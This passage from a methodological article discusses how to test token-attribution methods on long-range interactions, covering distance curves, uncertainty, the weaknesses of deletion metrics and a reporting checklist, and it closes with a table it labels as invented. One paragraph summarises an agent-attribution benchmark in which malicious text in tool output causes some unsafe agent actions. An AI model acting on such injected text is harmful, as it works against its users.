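|---|---|---|
| One pair, random top 2 of 200 positions | 1% | 0.005% |
| Main task, random top 4 of 200 positions | 2% | 0.03% |
| Main task, random 4 of the 10 letters | 40% | 13% |

In the main task, a both-found rate of 13% is more than 400 times the rate for randomly chosen positions, but it is not evidence that the method separates A and B from the decoys.

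### Curves by distance

Each method needs two graphs, with the nine test distances on the horizontal axis. The first shows the average score of A and B beside the double-replacement effect, each divided by its value at distance 1, which serves as the control. If a method misses even neighbouring pairs, the experimenter should plot the raw scores instead, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies noise.

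The second graph shows the both-found rate, which can fall even if a method is accurate. Suppose the classifier's response to A and B drops by 70% at long range, and a method's scores for A and B drop by the same proportion. The two curves in the first graph then coincide, but filler tokens that the classifier responds to slightly may outrank A or B. The second graph therefore needs a reference curve too. For the XOR task, the experimenter can replace the token at each of the 200 positions in turn, rank the positions by the measured change, and plot how often both A and B are in the top four. This takes 201 runs per sequence, or about 1.8 million for the 9,000 test sequences.

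Few published tests split their results by distance. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that does. It covers agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a file system. Chen, Sun and colleagues collected 1,351 records of agents and, with a language model's help, marked the main cause of one action in each. The cause might be a user's instruction or malicious text in a tool's output. Distance is the number of steps from the cause to the action. The benchmark doesn't test classifiers, and the main results concern a single cause, not a pair of causes.

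Chen and colleagues tested two methods. Leave-one-out removes one step and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The incremental method reveals the steps in order and credits each with the change in the action's likelihood. The table shows how often each method ranked the marked cause first.

| Action | Leave-one-out, distance 1 | Leave-one-out, distance 2 or more | Incremental, distance 1 | Incremental, distance 2 or more |
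|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 100% | 12% | 100% | 47% |
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% | 41% | 30% |
| Refusal | 95% | 45% | 18% | 13% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attribution gets harder with distance. But the number of candidates also grows with distance, because a method looking for a cause d steps back must choose among at least d candidates. Chen and colleagues point out that the distance-1 cases in the first row had only two candidates, the system message and the instruction. A random guess would have been right half the time. Comparing each result with its own chance level would separate the two effects.

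The 12% for leave-one-out is surprisingly low. The average distance in those cases was about 4, so a random guess would succeed at least 20% of the time if a system message was again the only step before the instruction. Leave-one-out is a form of occlusion, so its formula cannot favour nearby steps. A likely explanation is that later steps repeat the instruction's content, so removing the instruction changes little, as under OR. The benchmark reports no separate measurement of replacement effects that could confirm this.

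### Uncertainty from inputs, training and the reference

If a method finds both positions in 50% of 500 sequences, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. With the generator's 1,000 sequences per distance, it extends about 3 points. A difference between two distances is less certain than either rate. For refusals, the incremental method's success rate fell by 5 points with distance. With about 205 cases in each group, the interval for that difference extends 7 points either way, so the fall could be due to chance.

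These intervals apply to one trained classifier. A classifier trained on the same data with a different seed may use the positions differently or saturate elsewhere. In the random-data experiment of Kamp and colleagues, the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the position preferences of two seeds was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, where 0 means no difference.

Suppose five classifiers give both-found rates of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, each on 500 sequences. The average is 50%, with an interval of plus or minus 2 points if the 2,500 results are pooled as if they were independent, or plus or minus 29 points if the five classifiers are treated as the sample. Only the second interval accounts for how much classifiers trained in the same way differ. It is an interval for their average rate, so the rate for a single new classifier could still fall outside it.

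The effect of distance may still be clear in such a case, because each classifier can serve as its own control. If the five rates fall by 14, 16, 15, 17 and 13 points between distance 1 and distance 150, the average fall is 15 points, with an interval of plus or minus 2 points. The experimenter should therefore calculate the difference for each classifier and then average the differences. Methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, also need several runs on the same classifier to show how much of the variation comes from the sampling.

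The double-replacement effects used as a reference are noisy as well. From the correlation r between two replacements of the same token, Jin and colleagues estimate the highest correlation that any method could reach with the average of the two effects as

√(2r / (1 + r))

With their r of 0.59 to 0.71, this gives a ceiling of 0.86 to 0.91. They call the estimate a heuristic because it treats the two replacements as equivalent measurements and because their correlations are based on ranks. Even so, it shows how much noise can lower the results at long range. If two sets of effects correlate at 0.7 for near pairs and 0.3 for distant ones, the ceiling falls from 0.91 to 0.68, and even a perfect method's correlation would fall by the same amount.

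### Why deletion measures are a poor substitute

In many studies, the decisive positions are unknown, so researchers judge a method by deleting tokens according to its ranking. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after deleting the highest-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. A good method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Zhou and colleagues point out that such measures fail on an OR of two active inputs, for the same reason occlusion does.

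Methods S and T show how misleading the results can be. The table assumes that a single pair is decisive and that the top two positions are deleted. Deletion replaces them with zeros for AND and OR, and with random bits for XOR on differing bits.

| Rule | Comprehensiveness: S, T, perfect method | Sufficiency: S, T, perfect method |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1/2, 1 | 1, 1/2, 0 |
| OR | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2, 0 |
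| XOR | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 0 |

S never finds the earlier position, but under AND and XOR it has the same comprehensiveness as a perfect method, because deleting one member of the pair lowers the output as much as deleting both. On sufficiency, S does worse than a perfect method under these two rules but gets a perfect result under OR, where one position is enough to keep the output at 1. The two measures disagree about S and T under every rule, and someone working with real text doesn't know which rule applies.

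Combining the measures doesn't solve the problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which compares methods for images, subtracts the area under a deletion curve from the area under an insertion curve. These curves track the output as the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed or added. If the curves stopped at two positions, the corresponding difference would be comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which is 0 for both S and T under all three rules. The full curves also depend on where the missed positions rank. The study perturbs the image in two ways because earlier work had found that the results can depend on such settings.

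Deletion can also produce inputs unlike the training data. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes softer versions of the two measures, which mask only part of a token. This may keep the altered inputs closer to the training data, but a redundant partner can still supply the information that a partly masked token loses.

Other measures involve retraining the classifier without the highest-ranked features and checking whether its accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues explain why this fails with redundant features. If the original model used only one feature and the retrained model does equally well with another, the first will wrongly appear unimportant.

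*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared deletion-type measures with ground truth on synthetic time series whose decisive features were known. The deletion-type measures often suggested that attribution scores were better for one class when the ground truth showed the opposite.

When there is no ground truth, the double-replacement test on a method's top two positions is more informative, although it can't reveal a pair the method missed.

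### How the choice of test set changes the result

Even when the ground truth is known, the results of testing attribution methods can depend on the kind of knowledge tested. In a University of Washington dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) compared gradient size (the sum of the absolute derivatives for a token) with gradient times input on three language models of about 7 billion parameters each.

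Serrano used three kinds of test sentence. The first were artificial sentences from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb despite a distracting noun. The second tested the same grammar in sentences that the models had generated and to which they assigned much higher probability. In the third, also generated by the models, the model had to produce the name of a book's protagonist from the book's title.

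Serrano measured the fraction of the preceding tokens that a user, checking them in order of score, would go through before reaching the first relevant one. A lower fraction is better. Each cell gives the results for gradient size, gradient times input and a random order.

| Test set | Llama 2 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar sentences | 0.35, 0.54, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.54, 0.54 |
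| Model-written grammar sentences | 0.34, 0.35, 0.44 | 0.21, 0.41, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.43, 0.41 |
| Books and protagonists | 0.34, 0.24, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.38, 0.23, 0.24 |

On both grammar sets, gradient size is the best choice for Llama 2 and Mistral, but neither gradient size nor gradient times input is useful for OLMo. On the books, gradient size is worse than a random order for all three models, and gradient times input is no better than random for Llama 2 and Mistral. Serrano concludes that the ground truth should resemble what users will want to explain, but that unnatural sentences may do little harm.

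The second half of that conclusion is less secure for Llama 2, where gradient size's clear lead on the artificial sentences almost disappears on the model-written ones. The first half is also complicated, because for grammar the methods explained why the model preferred one verb form to the other, but for books they explained the probability of the name alone. This difference could partly explain the change in results. The book sentences were also longer, although splitting them by length didn't restore the earlier ranking. Most test sets had only about 100 sentences, one had 38, and the tables give no intervals.

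Serrano's measure also stops at the first relevant token, so Method S could do well on it without finding the second. This means the measure can't show whether a method recovers a pair. The results also aren't split by distance. A test of long-range interactions should use more than one rule, such as equality as well as XOR, and a method shouldn't be recommended for natural text just because it passed on lettered tokens.

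### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. Their survey is organised around five choices that define a method: how it treats absent features, what it compares the input with, the path it follows between the two, the perturbations it samples and the quantity it conserves when passing scores backwards. A test of long-range interactions should report the choices that apply, along with the following:

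1. The rule for the label, the sequence length, the decoys, and how the generator drew distances and placements.
2. The number of classifiers trained and the number that learned the task, with accuracy and the double-replacement effect at each distance.
3. The output explained, the baseline, the number of samples or steps, and the treatment of signs and ties.
4. The both-found rate and the rates for the earlier and later positions, with the value of k. For pair scores, how often the right pair ranks at the top.
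5. The chance level for random positions, the level for random letters, and the both-found rate when measured replacement effects set the ranking.
6. Curves by distance, with separate results for near pairs placed at the ends of the sequence.
7. Intervals across classifiers as well as inputs, and the agreement between repeated measurements of the reference effects.
8. Any sequences left out, counted separately for each distance.
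9. The choices made before the main test, including the baseline and the comparison that will decide the outcome, which Jin and colleagues fixed before computing their confirmation results.

The ninth item matters because nine distances and several methods offer many comparisons, some of which will show a drop by chance.

### An invented example

All numbers in the following table are invented. They are averages over ten trained classifiers of each type on the generator's main task, with k = 4. The effect shown is the ratio of the double-replacement effect at distance 180 to that at distance 1. "Replacement" ranks positions by the measured effect of replacing each one. The interval around each rate extends at most 4 points either way.

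| Classifier and method | Effect | Both found, distance 1 | Both found, distance 1 at the ends | Both found, distance 180 | Earlier and later found, distance 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type, replacement | 0.97 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98%, 98% |
| First type, Method U | 0.97 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 97%, 96% |
| First type, Method V | 0.97 | 93% | 92% | 4% | 5%, 96% |
| First type, Method W | 0.97 | 12% | 13% | 13% | 40%, 41% |
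| First type, Method X | 0.97 | 35% | 92% | 90% | 94%, 95% |
| Second type, replacement | 0.30 | 97% | 97% | 44% | 64%, 65% |
| Second type, Method U | 0.30 | 94% | 94% | 41% | 62%, 60% |

- First type, replacement: The classifiers use the distant pair almost as strongly as the near one, and ranking by measured effects finds both positions at either distance. Low rates for other methods on these classifiers are therefore errors.
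- First type, Method U: The method finds the pair at both distances, with no sign of a locality bias.
- First type, Method V: At long range, the method finds the later position but almost never the earlier one. It does find near pairs at the ends, half of which lie in the first 20 positions, so a dislike of early positions isn't the cause. If V also finds E and F 97% of the time each, its precision at 4 is 74%, which would hide the failure.
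- First type, Method W: The rates match a random choice of four letters. The method recognises letters but not the ones that matter, and it does so equally badly at every distance.
- First type, Method X: The method seems to do better at long range, but it does just as well on near pairs at the ends. It favours the ends of the sequence.
- Second type, replacement: These classifiers respond much less to distant pairs, and even a ranking by measured effects often misses one or both positions.
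- Second type, Method U: The rate falls by 53 points, the same as for the ranking by measured effects. The fall comes from the classifiers, so it is no evidence of a locality bias in Method U.
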